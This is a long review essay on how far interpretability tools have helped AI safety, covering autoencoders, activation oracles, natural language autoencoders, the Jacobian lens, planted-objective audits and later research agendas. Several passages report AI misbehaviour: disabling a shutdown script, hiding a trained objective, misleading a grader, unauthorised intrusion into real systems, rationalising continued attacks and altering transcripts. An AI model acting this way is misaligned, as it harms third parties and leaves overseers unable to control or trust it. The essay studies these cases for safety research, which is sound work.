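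Activation oracles also give no reliable sign of when they are wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) tested four of them on models trained to keep a secret word. The oracles were correct on 17% to 65% of samples.

### Where the tools won

The clearest successes came when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. While preparing their test of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the autoencoder latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was detecting question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data before the comparison, so the linear probe that won had benefited from a correction the autoencoder helped them make.

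Autoencoders also helped in AuditBench on one version of a model biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with an autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. The autoencoder's latents for regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. In other work, researchers have used autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a named person, which nobody had set out to detect.

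Simple methods can also lead to discoveries. Kantamneni and others found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. On the regulation case, an activation oracle succeeded in 14 runs and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15. So autoencoders are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but few experiments show that they suggest better ones than a simpler search would. There is much stronger evidence that a probe is the better choice once someone has a definite concept and some labelled examples.

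### Google DeepMind changes its aim

After the harmful-request results, the DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced that near-complete reverse engineering of networks was no longer its main goal. The team now seeks partial understanding that helps with particular safety problems. Barez and colleagues call this *pragmatic interpretability* and distinguish it from *ambitious interpretability*, which aims at a complete account of how a model works.

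The team's main rule is to check progress on a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones. One example is extracting a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. Success on the task must be evidence of progress on the larger problem. In 2024 the team instead judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents. Looking back, it couldn't say what a somewhat lower error would let anyone do.

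Its second rule is to try the simplest method first. The team applied this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. Some OpenAI coding models later resisted shutdown even with a similar instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

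The team argued that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, because the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding.

One critic replied that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. The critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because we forget the many curious people who found nothing. The team accepted that the objection might be right and that part of the field should work this way, but it expects researchers to do too much of this work anyway because they enjoy it. As a compromise, the team explores freely for about two weeks and then checks whether the findings predict anything.

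The DeepMind team's best example of pragmatic work partly supports the critic. In that example, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. The DeepMind team reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. His view is a good reason to test finished ideas on a task, but a weaker reason to let the task determine what to study.

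Tools can also do well on a proxy task and fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", but misses a model that deceives people strategically. AuditBench shows how easily this could happen, since some tools helped on one kind of trained model and did harm on another. A team that had tuned its tools on the first kind would have seen steady progress even if the tools did harm on the second, and nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

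### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, published a defence of the ambitious goal in the same month. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information but can mislead. A proper debugger immediately shows the programmer which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this difference matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would if a model were only pretending to share its developers' aims.

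Gao's other argument is that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. A fix found by trial and error on today's models may fail without warning on very different future ones. Gao also argues that ambitious work can get feedback, since researchers can measure whether their circuits are getting smaller while still doing the task.

Those measurements show progress on the circuits researchers choose to study, but they don't show that the circuits will be useful for safety. *Pando* comes closer to testing Gao's first argument, because some of its models produced false descriptions of their own behavior. Circuit tracing should have had an advantage on those models, but it gave no reliable benefit. This result counts against the present tools more than against the goal, because attribution graphs are far from a complete explanation and the researchers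 applied them to an ordinary dense model.

The best result supporting Gao's view is still the bracket-counting circuit. Researchers used it to predict mistakes in a sparse model, and dense models turned out to make the same mistakes. The argument for ambitious interpretability would be much stronger if researchers made a similar prediction about a large model, on a question that prompting and probes had failed to answer.

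## What the tools have done in safety work on frontier models

In 2024, developers judged a model's safety almost entirely by its behaviour rather than its internals. This was still normal in March 2025, when Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* described safety testing as mainly a check on whether AI systems ever appear to behave badly. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test would pass such a check. Anthropic has since used interpretability tools on several of its production models, and most of the published cases concern those models.

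### Four teams look for a planted objective

Anthropic began with a practice exercise in which the organisers knew the right answer. One group of researchers invented 52 errors that a *reward model* might make. A reward model scores another model's answers during training and is supposed to imitate human judgement. One of the errors was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.

The group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The group also trained it never to admit this aim.

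Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first group had trained it. Only three of them could search a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with data answered correctly, and the fourth did not.

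The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the latents it activated. One responded to training documents about reward-model errors, so the team could read those documents and collect the full list of errors.

The researchers later typed the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the incriminating documents just as well. That made the autoencoder's result weaker evidence that it had extracted something the model was hiding. The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for such a recipe returns other recipes, but the latents active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model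 errors. Anthropic switched these latents on and off and established that they were one cause of the chocolate.

The game was easier than a real investigation would be, because the auditors knew that something was wrong with the model and a small set of documents accounted for the whole problem. Outsiders who audit a commercial model usually have no access to its training data, so their position is closest to that of the team that failed.

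### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

The first prominent use of these tools on a released model came with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model almost never misbehaved in Anthropic's safety tests, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. This behaviour, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, made the good results hard to interpret, because the model might have behaved worse in a situation it took to be real.

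Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent being tested, and subtracted them while the model ran. The model then misbehaved more often. Some of its good behaviour in the tests had apparently depended on recognising that it was being tested, which researchers could not have established from its answers alone.

Steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to the chosen concept, so these experiments need a control. The obvious one is to add random directions of the same size. If the random directions also increase misbehaviour, only the excess over their effect counts as evidence about evaluation awareness. Even a well-controlled experiment doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because nobody uses the steered version.

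Anthropic used a similar technique on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors found the direction by subtracting the activations on a prompt stating that the model is being tested from those on a matched prompt without that statement. They then steered the model with this direction at about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, which generally left the model's writing coherent.

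### Turning activations into sentences

The main subject of that paper is a new tool. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose, and training rewards descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the target model on some text and save one activation from a middle or late layer, scaled to length 1.
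2. A *verbaliser*, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives this activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. A *reconstructor*, another copy that stops at the chosen layer, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation.
4. Training compares the two activations. The reconstructor learns to reduce the difference directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller difference.

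The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

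The score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the verbaliser started as a plain copy of the target, it wrote nonsense because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. NLA descriptions therefore sound like accounts of a model's thinking partly because of another model's guesses about what such accounts should look like.

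The two networks could also have developed a private code, so the researchers shuffled the points in a description, paraphrased it or translated it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

#### Finding the cause of odd behaviour

NLA descriptions have been most convincing when they led to something researchers could check another way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. The team then searched the training data and found such examples.

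In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to mislead anyone.

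In a training transcript that looked worse, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then added a line of code stating that it hadn't used one. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead it.

#### Evaluation awareness that the model doesn't write down

Researchers have used NLAs in the same way to look for evaluation awareness that never appears in a model's text. They picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a response as aware if at least one description did.

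According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

The low figure for real conversations matters because flagging a response when any one of 50 tokens triggers the tool could easily inflate the results. If each token independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, the tool would flag about 5% of responses by chance. The observed rate on real traffic implies a false positive rate of less than about 1 in 5,000 tokens.

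False positives might still be more common on benchmarks, because benchmark questions look like exam questions. Some positive descriptions only named the benchmark, and a model can represent that a prompt resembles a known set of programming problems without treating the situation as a test of its conduct. The researchers tried to address this by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. But the rewriting also removed the exam-like wording, so the decreases could reflect either less awareness of being tested or fewer false positives.

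The researchers also steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness while keeping the prompts the same, and the measurements moved accordingly. This partly tests whether the NLA can detect a direction they had just added, and it would be surprising if it couldn't.

NLAs also miss cases of evaluation awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, they detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it. Even for tokens right next to a written suspicion, the NLA descriptions often didn't mention any suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being evaluated.

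#### The planted objective again

The team also returned to the model from the 2025 audit, with an AI agent as the auditor. With an NLA but no training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest gain from the method so far, since the human team without training data had failed.

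Two details make this result less impressive. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, which had read the documents about reward-model errors, so the NLA had indirect access to their contents. The researchers also trained it at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model errors. An NLA at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connects them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

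With a success rate of 15%, a clean audit also provides almost no reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and the auditor finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden objective only from 10% to about 8.6%. Twenty attempts would find it 96% of the time if they were independent, but attempts with the same tool at the same wrong layer would probably all fail together.

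#### Invented details

NLA descriptions often include plainly false claims. For the rhyme about the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

The descriptions are right more often about the general theme than about names or quotations, and claims that recur across the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Removing a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

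Researchers can catch an invented quotation by looking at the prompt, but they have no comparable check for an invented motive. Unlike a linear probe, which only multiplies and adds, the verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation what a model in that situation would probably be thinking and write that down.

Interventions can partly check whether a description matches something the model uses. The team edited a description of the rabbit rhyme so that it referred to a mouse, turned both versions into activations and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, so some of the description's content corresponds to something the model uses, at least for rhymes. Nobody has shown the same for most of the claims about motives.

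### The Jacobian lens and the "workspace"

NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so running them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens takes an impractical amount of compute. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, from July 2026, describes an activation as a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output. It gives much less detail than an NLA but needs only one matrix per layer.

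The *Jacobian* is a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one number late in the model changes when one number at an earlier layer changes slightly. The sensitivities depend on the text, so the method calculates them at many token positions and averages them. In outline:

$$\bar{J}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial h_L^{(n)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(n)}}, \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,h_\ell$$

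Here $h_\ell$ and $h_L$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ and at the last layer, $n$ runs over the sampled positions, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every token. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good readout from a middle layer would include "Texas", although the model outputs only "Austin".

An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens accounts for the average effect of those layers, which sparse autoencoders, like the logit lens, ignore.

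Anthropic published the lens with the finding that Claude has a kind of mental workspace, which Anthropic says holds "internal thoughts that don't appear in the model's output." The name comes from global workspace theory in psychology, which says that information becomes conscious when many separate processes in the brain can use it. The claim about Claude is functional, meaning that the model holds some concepts in a form that later computation uses, even when it doesn't write them.

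If this is right, a safety monitor would have a definite place to look for unwritten reasoning. But the lens can only show concepts that have a word in the model's vocabulary, so it would show "Texas" more easily than an intention that takes a sentence to express. The average also hides any effect that depends strongly on context.

Corrections to the lens followed within months. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that very noisy sensitivities at some positions distort the average because every position has equal weight. For example, if a sensitivity is 1 at nine positions and −21 at a tenth, the average is −1.2, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten positions.

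Their version, the J++ lens, sorts each layer's activations into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It combines these using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words and includes an earlier correction, the R-lens, which calculates the sensitivities by a different rule to make the readouts from early layers more faithful.

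In work they present as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens was more reliable on their tests than both earlier versions at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The result suggests that the original lens missed or garbled some of what it should have found, so a concept's absence from that lens's readout is poor evidence that the model wasn't using it.

### Investigating real incidents

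In the summer of 2026, interpretability tools had their first prominent use on harm that had already happened. Anthropic reported that several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security exercises, which were supposed to be sealed off from the internet but had been misconfigured. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed the investigators' open questions, including whether the models had realised the systems were real and had knowingly disregarded the signs. The investigators planned to use interpretability methods to help answer them.

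The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation while it acted against real systems. Anthropic examined the transcript with NLAs and with a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. The main results were:

| Question | Result from the model's internals | Reason for caution |
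|---|---|---|
| Did the model have doubts when it called the environment simulated? | Representations of words such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text | The difference is small, and single words are hard to interpret |
| Did it represent the environment as real while calling it simulated? | NLA descriptions indicated this for 44 of 234 actions (19%) | NLAs invent details |
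| Was it making excuses when it told investigators that its actions were harmless? | Stable signs of this appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | The answers argued for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification" may only summarise the text |

Anthropic called this evidence "weakly suggestive" and inconclusive by itself. The most useful number missing from the second row is how often NLAs describe an environment as real when the model is in a simulation and has good reason to believe that it is. Without that baseline, nobody can say whether 19% is high.

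A comparison of this kind does exist for a second model, an internal research model that often said it wouldn't proceed against real targets but then found a reason to continue. NLAs gave stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But at a rate of about 5%, a group of 15 answers would contain no such signs about half the time, so the strength of this comparison depends on how many answers were in the second group.

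The stronger evidence came from experiments that didn't examine the model's internals. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also reran the model from various points with altered evidence to see what would have stopped it. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

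Still, the incident showed why people want another source of evidence. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A check on the model's internals might not have had that weakness. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, too long for NLAs to cover a whole session, but a lens or linear probe that needs less compute might have done so.

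The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a separate incident in its own testing. It ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued. Anthropic later published an assessment of this incident too.

Other investigators had no internals to examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and that OpenAI's own 51-page report doesn't mention interpretability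 work either. The main model involved was no longer available, even for questioning.

The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either, because METR found that the agents had slightly altered about 7% of those it checked. Reading activations would have given the investigators evidence that was harder for the agents to edit. But the agents worked over long sessions in a complicated environment, where current tools are weakest, so it isn't clear how much the investigators would have learned.

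### Anthropic's team changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that models don't write about, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and do basic research on how models think and generalise.

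One reason is that, after the incidents, people inside and outside the company wanted to know what the models had represented when they acted and which parts of the situation had influenced them. Researchers can't postpone such questions until they have a complete account of the network.

The other main reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop working as a way to monitor it, because a model that can solve a problem within its activations need not leave a written record of its steps. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

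This affects how much weight to give the comparisons in which simpler methods won. Prompting and reading transcripts did well on models whose text revealed much of what mattered. If future models reveal less in their text, those methods will get worse, while a probe or a lens may not. That is a good reason to build tools that read internals now, though the existing ones may not be good enough when people need them.

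The change also has a drawback. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs describe what an activation contains but can't show which algorithm the model runs or how it combines information across layers. They also note that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though a probe could detect it. A team that relies on verbal descriptions and gives mechanistic work less priority could miss this kind of problem, which the mechanistic work might catch.

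Lindsey presents the new direction as a response to urgent needs, and the case for it would hold even if full decomposition were possible. With this change, the teams at two leading developers no longer treat a complete account of a network as their main goal, so researchers who still want one will have to rely more on other groups.

### Who can check the answers?

A grader could mark each answer in the planted-objective audit right or wrong, but the findings of the Mythos 5 investigation could not be checked this way. Its central question was whether the model represented its surroundings as real while calling them simulated, and researchers can observe that only through the tools being tested. Agreement between two tools is some evidence for a finding, but both read the same activations, and a pattern in those activations could produce the same error in both.

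The Russian answers were an unusually good case because the explanation pointed to faulty training data, whose existence could be checked. Explanations of motives rarely lead to anything as definite. The nearest equivalent is a prediction about behaviour, such as that removing a certain representation will stop it. Sonnet 4.5 passed a test of roughly this kind, and that result is better evidence than any description of what the model was thinking.

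The developer usually also decides which cases the public hears about. Anthropic trained the models, built the tools, chose the examples and published the results. It has reported many unflattering findings and admitted that its testing before release had not shown how serious the incidents would be. But readers can't tell how many NLA investigations found nothing useful. Lindsey and colleagues gave a success rate for their attribution graphs, and reporting one for NLAs would help a lot.

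Outside researchers can't repeat some results. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, and NLA descriptions mentioned the reward, but its answer didn't. Even the researchers who ran the experiment couldn't reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model, because it depended on small details of how they had generated the text.

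Outside checks have begun. Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models, and Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method. METR has agreed to investigate the Claude incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents. To check the claims about internal states, METR would also have to run the tools on the models' activations itself, including on simulated sessions where the correct reading is known in advance.

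## Which questions researchers list as unanswered

Researchers have published three long lists of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, in December 2022, January 2025 and November 2026. Each reflects its writers' interests, but comparing them shows which questions remain open and which have been settled or abandoned.

### Who wrote the inventories

The earliest of these lists is Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a series of blog posts for newcomers. Nanda sorted the problems into nine categories and graded them from A to D. A beginner might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while a D problem was an ambitious idea that still needed planning. He chose problems he expected beginners to make progress on and left out many important ones that were harder to state. The list is therefore good evidence that he saw a lot of easy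 work, but we can't infer much from it about which problems mattered most.

In July 2024 he added a note calling the list fairly out of date, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders. Jay Bailey's *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* let people record work on each problem, but it depends on volunteers, so it can't give a reliable count of how many have been solved.

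The second inventory, compiled by Sharkey and colleagues, covers weaknesses in the methods, ways to apply them to particular goals, and the field's social and political problems. Apollo Research combined the views of its 29 authors, from 18 organisations, on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. Individual authors may not agree with all of it.

The third is the survey by Barez and colleagues, a group of 27 led from the University of Oxford. They reviewed popular methods up to mid-2026 and asked what each one lets people do and whether people could do the same without it.

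None of the three groups polled the field. The lists aren't independent either, because Nanda wrote the first, co-wrote the second and gave comments on the third.

| Question | Nanda, 2022 | Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Barez and colleagues, 2026 | Answered or dropped by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are a network's basic units? | Open | Open | Open | Not answered |
| How can anyone check an explanation? | Open | Open | Open, and among the most pressing | Not answered, though researchers now know that several common scores mislead |
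| How can researchers cover a whole model? | Open, starting with single circuits | Open | Open | Programs label parts in bulk, but two leading teams have dropped full coverage as their main goal |
| How do mechanisms form in training? | Open, mainly for small networks | Open, including how to predict new abilities | Open | Partly answered in hindsight |
| What carries over to other architectures? | Open, mainly for image models and agents trained by reinforcement learning | Open | Open, mainly for newer designs | Some methods carry over, and agents trained by reinforcement learning no longer have a category |
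| What use is it? | Largely assumed | Open | Open, and the main subject | Partly answered |

No question in the first column has a full answer after four years. Questions this broad would stay open even in a productive field, so the narrower ones are a better measure of progress. For example, Nanda asked how a small transformer adds five-digit numbers, and Quirke and Barez studied integer addition in small networks in 2024.

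The last row changed most. In 2022 Nanda expected the work to be highly relevant to safety if people did it well, and his list was mostly about how networks work. By 2026 the main question was how useful the work was.

The change of aim also came from people who had helped write the lists. Nanda co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced the change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey, who announced the change at Anthropic, co-wrote the 2025 review. Neither team proved that full coverage is impossible.

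### How mechanisms form during training

Language models learn in a fairly consistent order. According to Barez and colleagues, they learn grammar early, accumulate facts slowly, and remain weak at reasoning throughout pretraining. Features for particular tokens form before abstract features and features shared between languages. The timing is mostly similar across training runs with different random starting points, although some runs differ a lot.

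Researchers know most about how induction heads form. In the models that Anthropic studied in 2022, these heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The team tracked how much the models gained from extra context with a simple score:

$$\text{score} = \text{loss at the 500th token} - \text{loss at the 50th token}$$

If the losses were 2.1 and 2.5, for example, the score would be −0.4, meaning that the longer context helps. The score changed abruptly while the heads were forming, but the overall loss showed only a small bump.

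This timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers changed the architecture to let the whole circuit form within one layer. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. This experiment is better evidence about how the ability develops than deleting a head from a finished model, which shows only that the model relies on that head once trained.

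#### Sudden abilities and smooth curves

Overall loss can fall smoothly even if each ability arrives suddenly, because the jumps happen at different times and average out. The reverse can also happen. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the test accepts only perfect answers. The pass rate is $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
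|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Steady improvement on single tokens looks like a sudden new ability on this test. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that this kind of scoring produces many of the reported jumps. Barez and colleagues accept that explanation for some jumps, but others also appear in continuous measures and in the models' internals.

Mechanisms can also change after they form. An algorithm can stay the same while the attention heads that carry it out change, and some induction heads later become heads that represent the task as a whole. An explanation that was correct at one point in training may therefore be wrong later, including after a company updates a model already in use.

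One group of researchers looks for such changes without deciding in advance which mechanism to track. They estimate the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$, which measures how flat the loss is around the trained weights. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\epsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

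For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ span a width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With loss $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A low $\lambda$ means many nearby settings work almost equally well, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution.

Wang and others calculated a version of $\lambda$ for each attention head in a two-layer transformer throughout training. Heads with the same function had similar curves, which helped the team find a circuit nobody had described. It handles common word sequences that may have gaps, such as "not only … but also". Calculating $\lambda$ for each head takes a lot of computation, and so far researchers have done it only in toy models.

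#### What anyone can forecast

Some forecasts of behaviour already work, though many of them don't use a model's internals. Barez and colleagues report three examples:

- Snell and others fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. From how this shift varied with the amount of fine-tuning data, they predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.
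- Jones and others estimated how often rare harmful answers would appear in use by extrapolating from a small sample of queries to as many as 1,000 times more.
- Abahana and others predicted from training statistics when a model would start exploiting errors in its reward. They ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 82% of the time.

Internal signals have had some success in predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Researchers have found directions in the activations for traits such as flattery, and can check before fine-tuning whether the training data would push a model along them. For pretraining, almost all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers designed their measures only after they had understood the finished mechanism, as they did with modular addition. Such results show that a warning sign existed, but not that anyone would have recognised it at the time.

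Reliable forecasts would let developers act before a dangerous ability appears. They can already remove some training data, and in one experiment, models with 6.9 billion parameters trained without material on biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of later training on it. But removing data can have side effects. In another study, deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of what remained about others. Nobody has yet combined monitoring, a preset threshold and a correction during a large training run.

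A convincing answer would be a forecast published before the training run. Researchers would name an ability, an internal measurement and the point in training when they expect the ability to appear, then test the forecast on several new models. They would also need to report false alarms and do better than a forecast based only on test scores and smaller models. Nanda's list includes a smaller version of this test. Some simple simulated agents learn the wrong goal, such as cutting down trees too fast for them to grow back, and he asked whether anyone could detect this from a new network's weights before running it.

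### Why other architectures break existing methods

Most tools of the past few years were designed for transformers in which every part of each layer processes every token. Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their MLP parts for each token. For an activation $h$, the output of such a layer is

$$y = \sum_{e \in S(h)} g_e(h)\,E_e(h)$$

where $E_e$ is one expert, $g_e$ is its weight in the mixture, and $S(h)$ is the set of experts the router has chosen. Some models have 8 experts per layer and others have 256 or more. A router that picks 8 of 256 has about $4 \times 10^{14}$ possible choices in a single layer, so a search for circuits has far more paths to consider.

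Activation patching also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose that patching an activation in layer 10 raises the score of the right answer by 2 points, but also makes the router in layer 14 choose a different expert. If researchers repeat the experiment with the router's choices fixed and the score rises by only 0.5 points, most of the original effect depended on the switch. Fixing the choices separates the two effects but doesn't explain why the router switched, much as attribution graphs don't explain attention patterns. Switches between experts also cause problems for the fast methods that estimate effects from gradients, because gradients measure gradual change and the switches are abrupt.

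*State-space models* such as Mamba differ more. A transformer can look back at separate vectors for all earlier words, so researchers can alter what it recorded at one name. A state-space layer instead keeps one state of fixed size and updates it at every word:

$$s_t = A_t\,s_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $B_t$ controls what the layer adds. Overwriting $s_t$ replaces everything the layer has kept from the text, not just one name. The layer also has no attention pattern to show which earlier word mattered.

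Researchers can recover something similar by expanding the equation. The contribution of word $j$ to the state at word $t$ is

$$A_t\,A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j\,x_j$$

If each $A$ were 0.9, about 35% of a word's contribution would remain ten words later. Ali and others used this approach to calculate attention-like weights for Mamba. But Mamba's $A$ and $B$ terms depend on the input, so changing one word can also change how much the layer keeps of other words. The expansion for a single text doesn't explain that effect.

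Diffusion models start with noise or blanks and refine the whole output over many steps. A diffusion language model can fill in words at several positions at once, so it has no single next-token score for researchers to track. If such a model answers "no" and then gives a reason, it may have generated the reason first. Researchers also have to choose which step to patch, as well as which layer. With 32 layers and 50 steps, each position has 1,600 combinations to test instead of 32.

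Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, model editing and some circuit analysis to state-space models, with varying success. Researchers have also begun to study neurons in mixture-of-experts models. Even if a steering vector works in Mamba, a state-space model, Mamba and a transformer may solve the same task in different ways.

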